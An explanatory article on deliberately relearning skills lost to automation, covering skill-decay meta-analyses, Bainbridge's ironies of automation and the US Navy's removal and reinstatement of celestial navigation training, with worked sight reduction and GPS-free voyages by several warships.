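# Deliberate re-skilling after automation dependence: celestial navigation, hand flying and smartphones

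## How skills fade under automation and what it means to relearn them

Re-skilling here means deliberately relearning a skill that people had handed over to a machine, though the word more often means retraining workers for a different job. Such relearning is uncommon. When a machine does a task more cheaply or more accurately than people can, they usually stop practising it, and after some years few of them can still do it well. Eventually they reach automation dependence, meaning they can no longer do the task acceptably without the machine.

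People and organisations sometimes decide to rely less on a technology they have adopted. The US Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars, after dropping it in favour of satellite navigation. Regulators and airlines have pressed pilots to fly by hand more often instead of using the autopilot. Parents and schools have restricted children's smartphones. These cases are newly relevant because people are giving whole stretches of work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and may later want some of that work back. What such decisions can achieve depends on how people lose and regain skills.

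### How fast an unused skill fades

Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice. The standard reference is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 178 results from earlier studies, with about 8,700 participants in total. In the typical study, experimenters trained people on a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice.

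To compare such different tasks, Arthur and colleagues expressed each loss as an effect size, d:

d = (average score at the retest − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. A d of −1 means the average score has fallen by one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that drop takes someone from the middle of the newly trained group to about its 16th percentile.

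| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Longer disuse goes with greater loss overall, but the loss does not increase steadily from row to row. A single skill would not be expected to be worse after two weeks than after three months, but the rows pool different studies of different tasks. The last row, which matters most for a skill automated years ago, has only three results. The article's abstract gives the loss after a year as −1.4, which its discussion wrongly equates with performance at less than 92 percent of the earlier level. A d of −1.4 means that the average person now scores below about 92 percent of the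 newly trained group, not that any particular fraction of the raw performance remains.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period but kept only procedural skills, those that involve a physical action. The loss in accuracy within a week was smaller than in the 1998 analysis, at −0.13, while the loss after more than a year was larger, at −2.51, based on seven results. Tatel suggests that the first-week loss was probably larger in the 1998 analysis because it included artificial exercises such as memorising nonsense syllables. The new figures suggest that people retain hands-on skills quite well for the first week, but after 8 to 14 days the average loss in accuracy was already −0.75.

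The best current estimates come from the journal version of that research, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after roughly six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. These figures still rely heavily on short experiments. In Tatel's dissertation, only 14 of 493 intervals without practice lasted more than a year. A smaller meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a milder average loss of −0.38 and no clear linear link with the length of disuse, but according to Tatel it had no data beyond 180 days, so it provides little evidence about skills unused for years.

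Skill loss also depends on the kind of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of −0.75 for physical tasks and −1.15 for cognitive ones, which involve problem solving and decisions. The loss was −0.32 when experimenters scored speed and −1.00 when they scored accuracy. These categories overlap, since most of the cognitive tasks were also accuracy tasks, and 88 percent of the data came from laboratories. Still, someone who puts an instrument away for a year seems more likely to remember how to handle it than how to turn its readings into a correct answer. Studies of airline pilots suggest the same pattern.

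Not every machine erodes its users' skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Skills decay from disuse, so a machine weakens them only to the extent that people stop doing the task.

### Why relearning is quicker than learning

The earliest experimenters on skill decay mostly used themselves as subjects, and they waited far longer before retesting than later researchers did. Tatel describes several of these studies. In one, published in 1906, a psychologist named Swift practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Another experimenter, Hill, learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested himself after 25 years without it and again after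 50 years, when he was over 80. Each time, the first attempts after the break fell short of the old standard, but regaining it took less time than the original learning. Psychologists call this reduction in time "savings".

The two main accounts of forgetting can both explain why relearning a skill takes less practice than learning it the first time. According to one, memory traces left by practice weaken without use. According to the other, the memory is still there, but later learning interferes with retrieving it. In either case, some of the first learning can remain after a person can no longer perform the skill, and new practice builds on it. Earlier training also seems to protect a skill in ways that a test at the end of a course will miss. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1979 study by the psychologist Harry Bahrick in which people with previous training retained more over the long term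 than others who had finished the course at the same level.

Savings help anyone planning a refresher course, but they are less reassuring for anyone relying on a fallback skill, meaning a human skill kept in practice for use when the automation fails or people cannot trust it. Tatel observes that the saying about skills coming back "like riding a bicycle" describes relearning better than retention. A returning cyclist wobbles at first, which does no harm on a quiet street, but a person giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation may not get a second try, because the first compressions can decide whether the patient lives. Many studies report only an average over several attempts at the retest, during which people begin to relearn, so the published figures probably understate how badly the first attempt goes.

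Savings also require that there was a first learning. Recent writing on AI in medicine has a useful pair of terms here, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is the loss, through reliance on a machine, of a skill that a person or profession once had. Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to learn the skill at all, because a machine did the task while they trained. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, suggest that never-skilling is the harder of the two to notice. A deskilled doctor's scores drop below what they used to be, whereas a doctor who never learned has no earlier score to drop from. They also say plainly that direct evidence of never-skilling among clinical trainees does not yet exist, so in medicine it remains a plausible worry. (Studies of AI users have so far measured the loss of existing skill more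 than the failure to form it.)

A deskilled veteran needs a refresher to recover a skill, but a recruit who never had it needs the whole course and somebody competent to teach it. Most organisations employ both kinds of people, and every retirement shifts the mix towards the second. An organisation that delays retraining therefore loses people who could have relearned the skill quickly, while the veterans who remain forget more of it.

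### Bainbridge's ironies

Disuse becomes a problem when people need the skill again. *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why they do need it and why the need comes at the worst time. The paper is mainly about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are slow and unreliable, and so automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which form an arbitrary set rather than one chosen to suit people's strengths. These tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

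Taking manual control of an automated process requires practised skill. An experienced operator moves the process to a new setting with few actions and the output reaches its target smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing back and forth. Since physical skills deteriorate with disuse, an expert who has spent years monitoring automation may have become a beginner again. Such an operator will also struggle to interpret how the process responds, because an odd reading could come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

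Automation also makes operators worse at diagnosing problems. People retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often, and they develop the knowledge needed for diagnosis only by acting on a process and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

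When an operator has to take over from automation, something has probably gone wrong, and the situation will call for unusual actions. The operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation has already removed the routine work that would have built that skill.

People also cannot make up for this by watching more closely. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated observers could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Even an attentive person is poorly placed to judge whether the computer is making certain decisions correctly, because the plant's owners installed it to make those decisions better than a person does.

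Bainbridge's first remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where managers find that laughable, they must provide simulator practice instead. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies for solving problems rather than set responses. The paper's last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

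Bainbridge accepts that some failures should be handled without a person on standby. A plant that can shut down simply and cheaply should do so automatically. Only an automatic response is fast enough for a failure that unfolds within seconds, as can happen in a pressurised-water reactor. The case for a fallback skill is strongest when a system cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in the air, and fails slowly enough for a person to help.

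Bainbridge's paper cites scattered studies for the separate steps of its argument, but no experiment in it tests the whole argument. The meta-analyses have since given a good deal of support to the step about skill decay. The step about generations of operators is more tentative. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge reported "some concern" that those plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. This problem was named never-skilling decades later.

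### What a reversal can restore

For the Navy, the airlines and the schools, a reversal is an organised decision to restore human practice of an automated task, or to restrict the device that displaced it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. That was not a reversal in this sense, because the operators acted on their own and against management's wishes.

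A decision to re-skill may restore the skill itself, regular practice of it, or human control of the task, and it is easy to get one of these without the others. Suppose a driver has followed a navigation app for ten years and can no longer cross town without it. Margondai and colleagues review research in which habitual GPS use predicted a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. The driver might spend a weekend with a road map until they can plan a route and follow it. They now have the skill, but it will start to fade again if they go back to using the app every day. If they switch the app off every Sunday, they get regular practice, though the app still finds the way for the rest of the week. If they delete the app and choose every route themselves, they take back control of the task. A driver can also regain control without the skill, for example when their phone dies on the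 motorway and they don't know the way.

Organisations can easily confuse having learned a skill, still having it, and using it in place of a machine. Passing an exam shows that a recruit had the skill that day. Banning a device puts people back in charge of what it used to do, whether or not they are good at it. An organisation that wants the skill only as a fallback can leave the machine in control nearly all the time, provided people practise often enough to take over.

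Four questions make the cases comparable. What event, threat or pressure triggered the decision to relearn the skill? Who made that decision, and did the same people have to do the practising? How much did people relearn, judged by what they could do rather than by how many attended a course? Did they keep practising?

Tatel estimated that, without consistent use, people lose all of their initial gain in accuracy after about 15 months. An organisation that runs one course and then goes back to automation would therefore lose the benefit in a little over a year. Maintaining a skill may take little practice, however. Accuracy held up better in studies where people occasionally used the skill between training and testing, even though in some of those studies they used it only in an earlier test.

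## Why the US Navy dropped celestial navigation and brought it back

The US Navy gave up celestial navigation in stages. In 1998 the Naval Academy at Annapolis, which trains many of the Navy's officers, cut the hours it spent teaching the subject, and in 2006 the Navy stopped teaching it to the fleet. Ships' navigators began learning it again in 2011 and Academy students in 2015. The officers who explained the return did not cite any accident caused by a ship losing GPS, but foresight was only part of the reason for the decision.

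A navigator takes a sight with a sextant, a hand-held instrument that measures how high the sun or a star is above the horizon. The navigator notes the exact time and looks up the body's position at that moment in an almanac. A calculation called sight reduction turns these figures into a line on the chart that the ship must be somewhere along. Lines from two or more bodies cross at the ship's position. Taking the sight is a physical skill, while reducing it is mostly arithmetic, and the Academy did not drop the two at the same time.

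### How the Navy let it go

By 1995 GPS could locate a receiver to within feet, according to the Associated Press' 2015 report *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Lt. Cmdr. Ryan Rogers, deputy chairman of the Academy's navigation department when the subject returned, estimated that a skilled celestial navigator gets within about a mile and a half. Rogers had studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before navigating aboard the cruiser Thomas S. Gates, where he never needed a sextant.

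The Academy first cut its celestial navigation teaching as a result of a general curriculum review. The review began in 1996, partly in response to a cheating scandal over which the Academy expelled 24 students. While the decision was pending, the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator reported that the Academy's oversight body, the Board of Visitors, had concluded that celestial navigation "is seldom used in the fleet". Frederick Davis, an associate dean, compared the subject to the slide rule and pointed out that the curriculum was already very full. By then, every new student received a computer with a navigation program called The Cap'n.

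Accounts differ on what the Academy then decided in 1998. According to the Associated Press, the superintendent, Adm. Charles Larson, consulted Navy ship commanders, cut the required second-year course and added lessons on computer navigation. But Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars*, written at the time, blamed the newspapers for a misunderstanding. By its account, the Academy had announced that software would replace pencil-and-paper sight reduction but that it would still teach the sextant. A Baltimore paper reported that students would no longer need to master the instrument, the Associated Press took this to mean the end of all celestial teaching, and The New York Times ran a sentimental editorial about the loss.

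Larson's successor, Vice Adm. John Ryan, also thought some of the articles had overstated the change. Carraway (1998) reported in *The Navigator's Newsletter* that Ryan had given assurances that the second-year navigation course would stay and that students would still learn the theory and practise with sextants on summer cruises. They would spend less class time working sights from tables.

The accounts from 1998 deserve more weight because they relay the Academy's own statements, while the other version dates from 17 years later. On that reading, the Academy gave up most of the hand calculation in 1998 but kept some theory and sextant practice. This also explains why *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's press release on the subject's return, puts its removal from the Academy in 2006. The Associated Press says midshipmen (the Academy's students) studied the subject until 1998,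 but adds that some lessons continued for a few years.

In 2000 the Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps (NROTC), which trains future officers at civilian colleges, also stopped teaching celestial navigation. In a 2002 speech to yachtsmen and history enthusiasts, Rear Adm. Richard West, the Navigator of the Navy, said of paper charts, "We're going to throw them all overboard!" According to Panbo's *Practical Navigators* (2002), which records the speech, West thought that sailors used to full electronic charting would cope badly with unfamiliar paper charts in an emergency, so keeping the old methods as a backup would only give them a false sense of security.

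Bainbridge's answer to the same problem was regular practice. West instead proposed making the electronics so reliable that nobody would need celestial navigation as a backup. He would use toughened computers and back up GPS with inertial systems, which track a ship's movement without outside signals. The plan depended on the electronics surviving enemy action or a flooded generator room.

In 2005 Capt. Zdenka Willis, the Navy's deputy navigator, told CHIPS, a Navy information technology magazine, that sailors were still learning to plot on paper so that they understood what the computer was doing. Willis expected that training to disappear within about three years, although the Navy would keep teaching the principles. In 2006 the Navy dropped celestial navigation as a core competency, and its 2010 manual of what new officers must know did not mention the subject.

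The Navy dropped celestial navigation because teaching it took up training time. Nobody in these accounts argued that it had stopped working. Rear Adm. Michael White, the head of Navy training in 2016, explained in KPBS's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) that young officers had needed the hours to learn the Voyage Management System, the Navy's electronic charting software. He said the software was complex and "we don't have infinite training time available".

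### What came back, and for whom

The reversal began in 2011, four years before most of the publicity, when the Navy restored celestial training for the officers who serve as navigators and assistant navigators on surface warships. Lt. Cmdr. Kate Meadows, a spokeswoman for the Navy's training command, confirmed the date to several reporters, but their articles give neither a reason for the decision nor the name of whoever made it. By about 2016 these officers were getting 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice at the Navy's surface warfare school in Newport, Rhode Island, as Ocean Navigator found. They learned to take sights, reduce them and plot the result. (An instructor from Newport later helped the crew of USS Essex sail from Hawaii to San Diego without GPS, as the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* recounts.)

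The Academy was slower than the ships' navigators, who had returned to celestial navigation in 2011. In 2013, an Academy official was still telling Ocean Navigator that the Navy's standard made encrypted GPS "the primary fix source in open ocean waters". Adm. Jonathan Greenert, then the Navy's most senior officer as Chief of Naval Operations, directed the return to celestial navigation, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. In 2015, the Navy made the subject a standing requirement by restoring it to its manual of officer competencies, and the Academy resumed teaching it that summer.

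The Naval Academy gave third-year students only three hours on celestial navigation within a much broader course, with slides, homework and tests based on a standard textbook. An Academy spokeswoman, Judy Campbell, told Ocean Navigator that students learned the concepts, "but they do not learn to use the sextant". Lt. Christine Hirsch, who taught navigation there, called it "baby-stepping" and thought the Academy could expand the lessons later. One student, Peter Hogan, held a sextant for the first time in class and was surprised by its weight. He thought that learning to use one could fill a whole year, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*.

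Some students got more than this outside the classroom. Nearly 600 were introduced to celestial navigation on summer cruises, and the offshore sailing team raced to Bermuda, switching off GPS 50 miles out. Arneson credits the summer group with "a practical understanding of the benefits" of celestial navigation, which is well short of being able to do it. Three hours of theory could give the ordinary student an idea of how the method works and perhaps a reason to learn it properly later, but could not teach it well enough to serve as a fallback.

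Published dates for the return also vary, mainly because sources describe different groups or because some count from the first lessons and others from the first graduates.

| Group | Teaching stopped | Teaching resumed | What they were taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Academy students | Cut back in 1998, ended by 2006 | Summer 2015, with the first graduates in 2017 | Three hours of theory |
| College trainees (NROTC) | 2000 | Pilot courses at three colleges in autumn 2015 | A similar short survey |
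| Ships' navigators and their assistants | 2006 | 2011 | 26 hours with sextant practice, by about 2016 |
| Enlisted quartermasters | 2006 | Planned for 2016, expanded after the 2017 collisions | 40 added hours |

Quartermasters are the enlisted sailors who specialise in navigation. The Newport course for ships' navigators began admitting a few senior quartermasters in February 2015, when it grew from four weeks to five, according to the U.S. Navy. For the rest, Meadows said the Navy was building a new curriculum that included the sextant and expected it to be ready in 2016.

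In July of that year, the delay caught the attention of Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa's office. Ernst had visited the destroyer USS Donald Cook and learned that Navy ships did not have to carry paper charts. The staff memo *Celestial Navigation Letter* (Freshley and Overland, 2016) recommended that she write to Navy Secretary Ray Mabus and supplied a draft. The draft welcomed the return of celestial teaching for officers but objected that the Navy still did not require basic training for enlisted sailors or up-to-date paper charts on every ship. It compared the Navy unfavourably with the Army and the Marine Corps, whose leaders were telling their people to get out their maps and compasses.

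The draft is unsigned and has no exact date, so it shows that one senator's office was concerned but not that anyone instructed the Navy to act. Its footnotes mostly cite press coverage, including the radio report that quoted White and the 2005 interview with Willis, although the staff had also checked the facts with the Navy's liaison officers. This kind of political pressure came after the Navy's decision, so it cannot have been the cause. The Navy was also already preparing the enlisted training requested in the draft.

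Quartermasters got their 40 extra hours only after two destroyers, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, were in deadly collisions in 2017. Investigators blamed poor training, among many other causes. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Bolsters Navigation Training for Quartermasters* describes a rewritten course that also added laboratory time and four weeks of navigation by landmarks and charts. A sextant doesn't help a crew avoid another ship, so the collisions were a reason to improve navigation training in general, including celestial navigation.

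### Why the Navy changed its mind

Most news reports in 2015 gave cyberattack as the reason, and the Associated Press wrote that "you can't hack a sextant". Rogers spoke of cyber vulnerabilities and said GPS had no backup. The Navy's official account was different. Meadows told HeraldNet that fear of cyberattack had played no part in the Academy's decision. Arneson wrote that cyber threats were not the most likely cause of electronic navigation failure, and listed worn-out systems, electrical faults and satellite malfunctions as other possible causes.

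Others in the Navy gave different accounts. Lt. Alex Reardon, who taught the new lessons, cited cyberattack as one reason students needed them. Arneson's release also quotes the head of the Academy's cyber security centre, who described celestial navigation as preparation for a battlefield "that's already out there". Meadows was a spokeswoman describing a decision by the Chief of Naval Operations, Greenert, whose reasons the release does not give. It seems safest to conclude that the Navy worried about losing its electronics for any reason, and that reporters picked the most newsworthy one.

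Jamming was a more concrete worry than hacking. Brian Weeden, a former Air Force officer who studied space security, told the radio reporters that anyone could buy GPS jammers on the internet, many of them made in Russia. He thought the Russians could probably also jam the signals reserved for the military. In a big war, an enemy might also shoot down the satellites.

Meanwhile, two groundings had shown the danger of relying too much on screens. The cruiser USS Port Royal ran aground in 2009 after several equipment and navigation failures. Navy investigators concluded that the crew still had enough working sensors and visual cues to prevent the grounding, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian hit a reef in the Philippines that its digital chart showed in the wrong place. Its navigation team had relied entirely on GPS positions and failed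 to heed lighthouses.

These accidents are weak evidence for bringing back the sextant. Guardian's GPS was working, and a perfect star sight would have put the ship in the same spot on the same faulty chart. Looking out of the window would have helped. The accidents are better evidence for White's second reason, a wish to get back to basics. White compared an officer who lacks the fundamentals to a driver who blindly follows the car's navigation system and ends up in the wrong place. Guardian's crew made this kind of mistake two years before the Academy's decision. However, none of the officers quoted named it as the reason for the decision, so its influence there is a reasonable guess.

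Reardon came close to needing the skill on a recent tour, when flooding in the generators cut all power to the ship. Some systems had batteries, but these would eventually run out, and Reardon found it "a little bit scary" not to be comfortable with celestial navigation. Reardon did not mention any harm to the ship. Incidents like this probably persuade the officers who live through them that the skill matters, but they seldom make the news.

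Foresight alone doesn't easily explain the timing, because people had foreseen the problem long before, and the Navy heard their warnings but cut the subject anyway. The 1998 New York Times editorial noted that a communications satellite had failed just before the news broke, silencing pagers across the country. A group of retired navigators had been making the same argument since the early 1980s.

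By 2015 the threat had changed, and it was also easier to find time to teach celestial navigation. According to White, electronic navigation had become easier to use over the previous decade and needed less training. The Academy could therefore more easily spare some of the hours that the Voyage Management System had taken from celestial navigation, and it asked for only three. The order from Greenert, the Navy's most senior officer, probably mattered too, since the Academy had shown no sign in 2013 of wanting the subject back. Under these conditions, a foreseen danger was enough to restore a few hours of theory. The ships' navigators got far more training on no stronger evidence of disaster, perhaps because finding the ship's position is their job.

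### Who could still teach it

The fleet had gone nine years without training in celestial navigation, which left a gap in officers' knowledge. "New lieutenants, they don't have that instruction," Rogers said in 2015. When Lt. Daniel Stayton asked a class of 20 midshipmen whether they had ever found their position from the stars, one raised her hand halfheartedly and another wavered. These students and the younger lieutenants had never learned the skill (never-skilling), so they would need more than a refresher course.

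The Academy could build on existing equipment and expertise. It still had its sextants, which had cost $1,500 each and which collectors had asked for in 1998. Rogers had trained in celestial navigation two years before the fleet stopped. The US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching the subject, and one of its instructors, Capt. Timothy Tisch, shared materials to help Annapolis rebuild its lessons. Tisch valued celestial navigation both as a backup and as a way to check GPS, which gives navigators a reason to use it even when GPS is working.

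Individual people kept the skill alive at sea. Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars* describes a navigator named Fox who had learned celestial navigation when early GPS gave a position only every eight to ten hours and crews relied on the stars in between. The ship's quartermasters had not taken a classroom course in it, so Fox taught them aboard. Such an arrangement lasts only until the person who knows the subject leaves the ship.

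The Coast Guard had kept the skill going on one ship, the tall ship Eagle, which carries dozens of sextants. The Coast Guard Academy dropped celestial navigation from its curriculum between 2005 and 2008, but cadets continued to use sextants aboard Eagle. Written policy required crews on the service's other large ships to stay proficient. According to the Naval Institute article, most of the sextants on those ships got less attention from officers on watch than from the people doing the annual property inventory.

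Experienced navigators set up the Navigation Foundation in 1981 to prepare for this situation. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain who helped to found it, later told the Associated Press that if an emergency forced the country to shut GPS down, it would be hard to train large numbers of people quickly, so the foundation kept in touch with everyone who had taught celestial navigation. Its membership peaked at more than 500.

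The Associated Press reported that The Navigation Foundation disbanded in 2002, but the foundation's own records contradict this. Carraway and Burch (2005), in *The Navigator's Newsletter*, counted some 500 active members and had just finished scanning 88 back issues. According to the foundation, it ceased to be a corporation in January 2009, and its members stayed in contact after that.

Carraway was right about what had gone wrong, whatever the date. The foundation began with 12 directors, most of them veterans of the Second World War or Korea and many of them textbook authors. By 2005 only two of them remained, and Carraway found it very hard to recruit experienced volunteers. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," Carraway said in 2015, at 88. The foundation had kept a list of people who could teach but had not trained enough younger ones to replace them. Its newsletters, which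 totaled more than 1,100 pages by 2005, are now free to download.

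## Navigating by sextant again: what the fleet could and could not do

By the end of 2015 the Navy was teaching celestial navigation in classrooms again, but a few hours of theory are not enough to navigate a warship across an ocean. Between 2016 and 2023 at least four crews made long passages by the sun and stars, without using GPS on the bridge. All of them arrived, though some had more expert help than most ships can get.

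### From a sight to a position

At any moment, a star is directly overhead at only one point on Earth. A navigator standing there would measure its altitude, the angle above the horizon, as 90 degrees. The altitude drops by one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) for every nautical mile the navigator moves away. If the star's altitude is 50 degrees, the point beneath it is 40 degrees away, or 2,400 nautical miles. The ship could be in any direction from that point, so it might be anywhere on a circle of that radius.

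To find out which part of the circle they are on, navigators start with a guess. They pick an assumed position near where they believe the ship to be, calculate the altitude the star would have from there, and compare it with the altitude they measured. The formula for the computed altitude, Hc, is:

sin Hc = (sin L × sin Dec) + (cos L × cos Dec × cos LHA)

L is the assumed latitude. Dec, the star's declination, is the latitude of the point beneath the star. LHA, the local hour angle, is how many degrees of longitude that point lies west of the assumed position. Each arcminute of difference between the measured and computed altitudes equals one nautical mile. If the measured altitude is greater, the ship is closer to the star's point than the navigator assumed.

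*Sight Reduction*, a chapter of the US government's navigation manual, includes an example set in the middle of the North Atlantic. Before dawn on 9 March 2016, a navigator who believes the ship is near 39° N, 45°26′ W measures the star Deneb at 08:58:27 Greenwich time. The sextant reads 50°34.4′. The navigator adds 0.2′ for the instrument's own error, then subtracts 8.0′ because the visible horizon appears lower from 68 feet above the water, and 0.8′ because air bends starlight. The corrected altitude is 50°25.8′.

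According to the almanac, Deneb at that second is above north-western Italy, at latitude 45°20.2′ N. The navigator assumes a position of 39° N, 45°36.3′ W, choosing the odd longitude so that the local hour angle comes to a whole number, 306°, which makes the printed tables easier to use. The formula then gives:

sin Hc = (0.6293 × 0.7112) + (0.7771 × 0.7029 × 0.5878) ≈ 0.7687

Hc ≈ 50°14′

The tables, which replace the trigonometry, give an altitude of 50°14.1′. The measured altitude is 11.7′ greater, so the ship is 11.7 nautical miles closer to Italy than the assumed position. The navigator measures 11.7 miles towards Deneb, which bears 063°, and draws a line at right angles to that direction to mark the ship's possible positions.

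The navigator needs a second line to find where along the Deneb line the ship is. In the same chapter, the navigator measures the sun about an hour later, which gives a line 4.4 miles from a new assumed position, in the direction of the sun. The navigator then moves the Deneb line by the distance the ship has sailed since the first sight and finds where the two lines cross. On these figures, they cross about six miles north and two miles east of where the navigator had thought the ship was.

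All of this depends on an accurate clock, because the Earth turns through one arcminute every four seconds. If the navigator's watch is four seconds fast, the calculated position will be one arcminute of longitude too far west, which is a nautical mile at the equator and about 0.8 of a mile at the latitude of the example. If the watch is a minute fast, the error at that latitude is nearly 12 miles.

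The Navy has a computer program called STELLA that does the whole calculation once a sailor has typed in the sights. A crew that has lost GPS therefore has to do only the sextant work and some plotting, unless it has also lost its computers and must do the arithmetic by hand.

### Essex sails home from Hawaii

The USS Essex crew prepared for that harder case. In February 2022 the 847-foot amphibious assault ship, with about 3,000 people aboard, sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego by celestial navigation. The navigator, Lt. Cmdr. Caroline Stanton, had proposed the voyage, and Walter O'Donnell, the lead navigation instructor at the surface warfare school in Newport, came aboard to help. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (Stanton's later surname) write that the bridge team went without GPS, the electronic charts of the Voyage Management System and even STELLA.

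The ship still had GPS. Sailors in the combat information center, away from the bridge, silently tracked its position and had orders to step in if it strayed 10 miles from the planned track. A quartermaster also logged the ship's position from a screen in the chart room, as Navy rules required. According to the U.S. Navy, nobody shared the logged positions with Stanton's team.

Stanton had been preparing the crew since the start of the deployment. On the way from San Diego to Guam, and again from Japan to Hawaii, the officers on watch and the quartermasters kept separate paper plots from celestial sights and compared them with GPS, so they could see their mistakes while those were still harmless.

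The ship was 5 miles off its track at the end of the first day without electronics. After that, by O'Donnell and Chlaupek's account, it stayed within 2 miles, and near San Diego the team was consistently plotting within a mile of the track. The Navy's report at the time gives a slightly worse result, an average of 2 miles off track. It also counts six days without electronics, while O'Donnell and Chlaupek count five. In both accounts, the ship stayed well within the 10-mile limit.

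The hardest adjustment was waiting between fixes. Navigators must see both the star and the horizon to take a star sight with a sextant, so they can normally do it only around dawn and dusk. The Essex team routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and cloud twice extended the gap to more than 15 hours. O'Donnell and Chlaupek call this "gut-wrenching" for sailors used to seeing their position continuously.

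Small errors have time to grow in such a gap. Suppose the ship steers one degree off course for 12 hours at 16 knots:

distance sailed = 16 × 12 = 192 nautical miles

distance off track = 192 × sin 1° ≈ 3.35 nautical miles

O'Donnell and Chlaupek round this up to "nearly 3.5", though their hourly figure of 565 yards also comes to 3.35 miles over 12 hours. An unnoticed current can cause a larger error. At half a knot across the track, it would carry the ship 6 miles sideways in the same time, and the crew would find out only when they sighted the morning stars. After an evening fix, Stanton's team worked out how far wind and current had pushed the ship, then chose a course to offset the same drift overnight.

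Calculating the sights by hand took three to four hours a day, and Stanton and O'Donnell were each on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day. The quartermasters could take sun sights and plot the results, but O'Donnell told the Navy's reporter that he or Stanton did the calculations in between. Hand calculation, which the Naval Academy had given up first, was still the scarcest skill on Essex.

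The voyage is good evidence that a well-prepared team can take a large ship across an ocean this way, but much weaker evidence that an average ship could do it. One of the two people doing the arithmetic teaches the subject for the Navy, and the crew had months of warning, which they would not have if an enemy jammed GPS. An error of five miles is also trivial in the middle of the Pacific but serious near a coast.

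### Who supplied the skill on other ships

Six years before the Essex voyage, the destroyer USS Benfold sailed from Yokosuka in Japan to Guam with a sextant, a stopwatch, a pocket calculator and some books. Its captain, Cmdr. Justin Harts, was hosting four students from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. Harts admits he was "pretty rusty" and not up to teaching it, so the students worked with the ship's quartermasters. Their first night's fix, from Mars and several stars, was within 5 miles of the GPS position. By the end, the two groups were competing daily for accuracy.

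The minesweeper USS Patriot tried an easier version in July 2020, travelling 1,100 miles along the west coast of Japan. The crew took sights by sextant but did the calculations with STELLA and plotted the results on a digital chart. As on Essex, the combat information center tracked the ship by GPS. Fairbanks (2020) reports in *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)* that cloud repeatedly hid the sun and stars, so the crew fell back on dead reckoning, estimating their position from the last fix, the course and the speed. They returned to their usual methods for the crowded approach to Sasebo.

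Patriot's navigator, Lt. Ben Pedersen, had trained in celestial navigation but never relied on it alone. "In navigation school they just give us the problems," Pedersen told Fairbanks, meaning that students received sextant readings ready to type into STELLA. At sea, Pedersen's team had to take the readings themselves, and the solutions didn't always come out neatly. An officer could pass that part of the course without having practised taking readings, the step most affected by weather and an unsteady hand.

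In June 2023, the destroyer USS Porter made an Atlantic crossing similar to Essex's. O'Donnell and Chlaupek say the navigator and senior quartermaster had expressed interest. The date fits Seapower's *USS Porter Returns from Deployment* (2023), which reports that the ship arrived in Norfolk, Virginia, from Europe on 16 June.

| Ship | Passage | Means of calculation | Reported distance off track |
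|---|---|---|---|
| Benfold, 2016 | Japan to Guam, 1,341 miles | Books and a pocket calculator | At most 4 miles |
| Patriot, 2020 | Western Japan, 1,100 miles | STELLA | Not given |
| Essex, 2022 | Hawaii to San Diego, over 1,800 miles | By hand | 5 miles on the first day, then about 2 |
| Porter, 2023 | Across the Atlantic | Not given | Not given |

Distance off track measures only sideways error. A crew could be on the right line but several miles further along it than they thought, and these figures would not show it.

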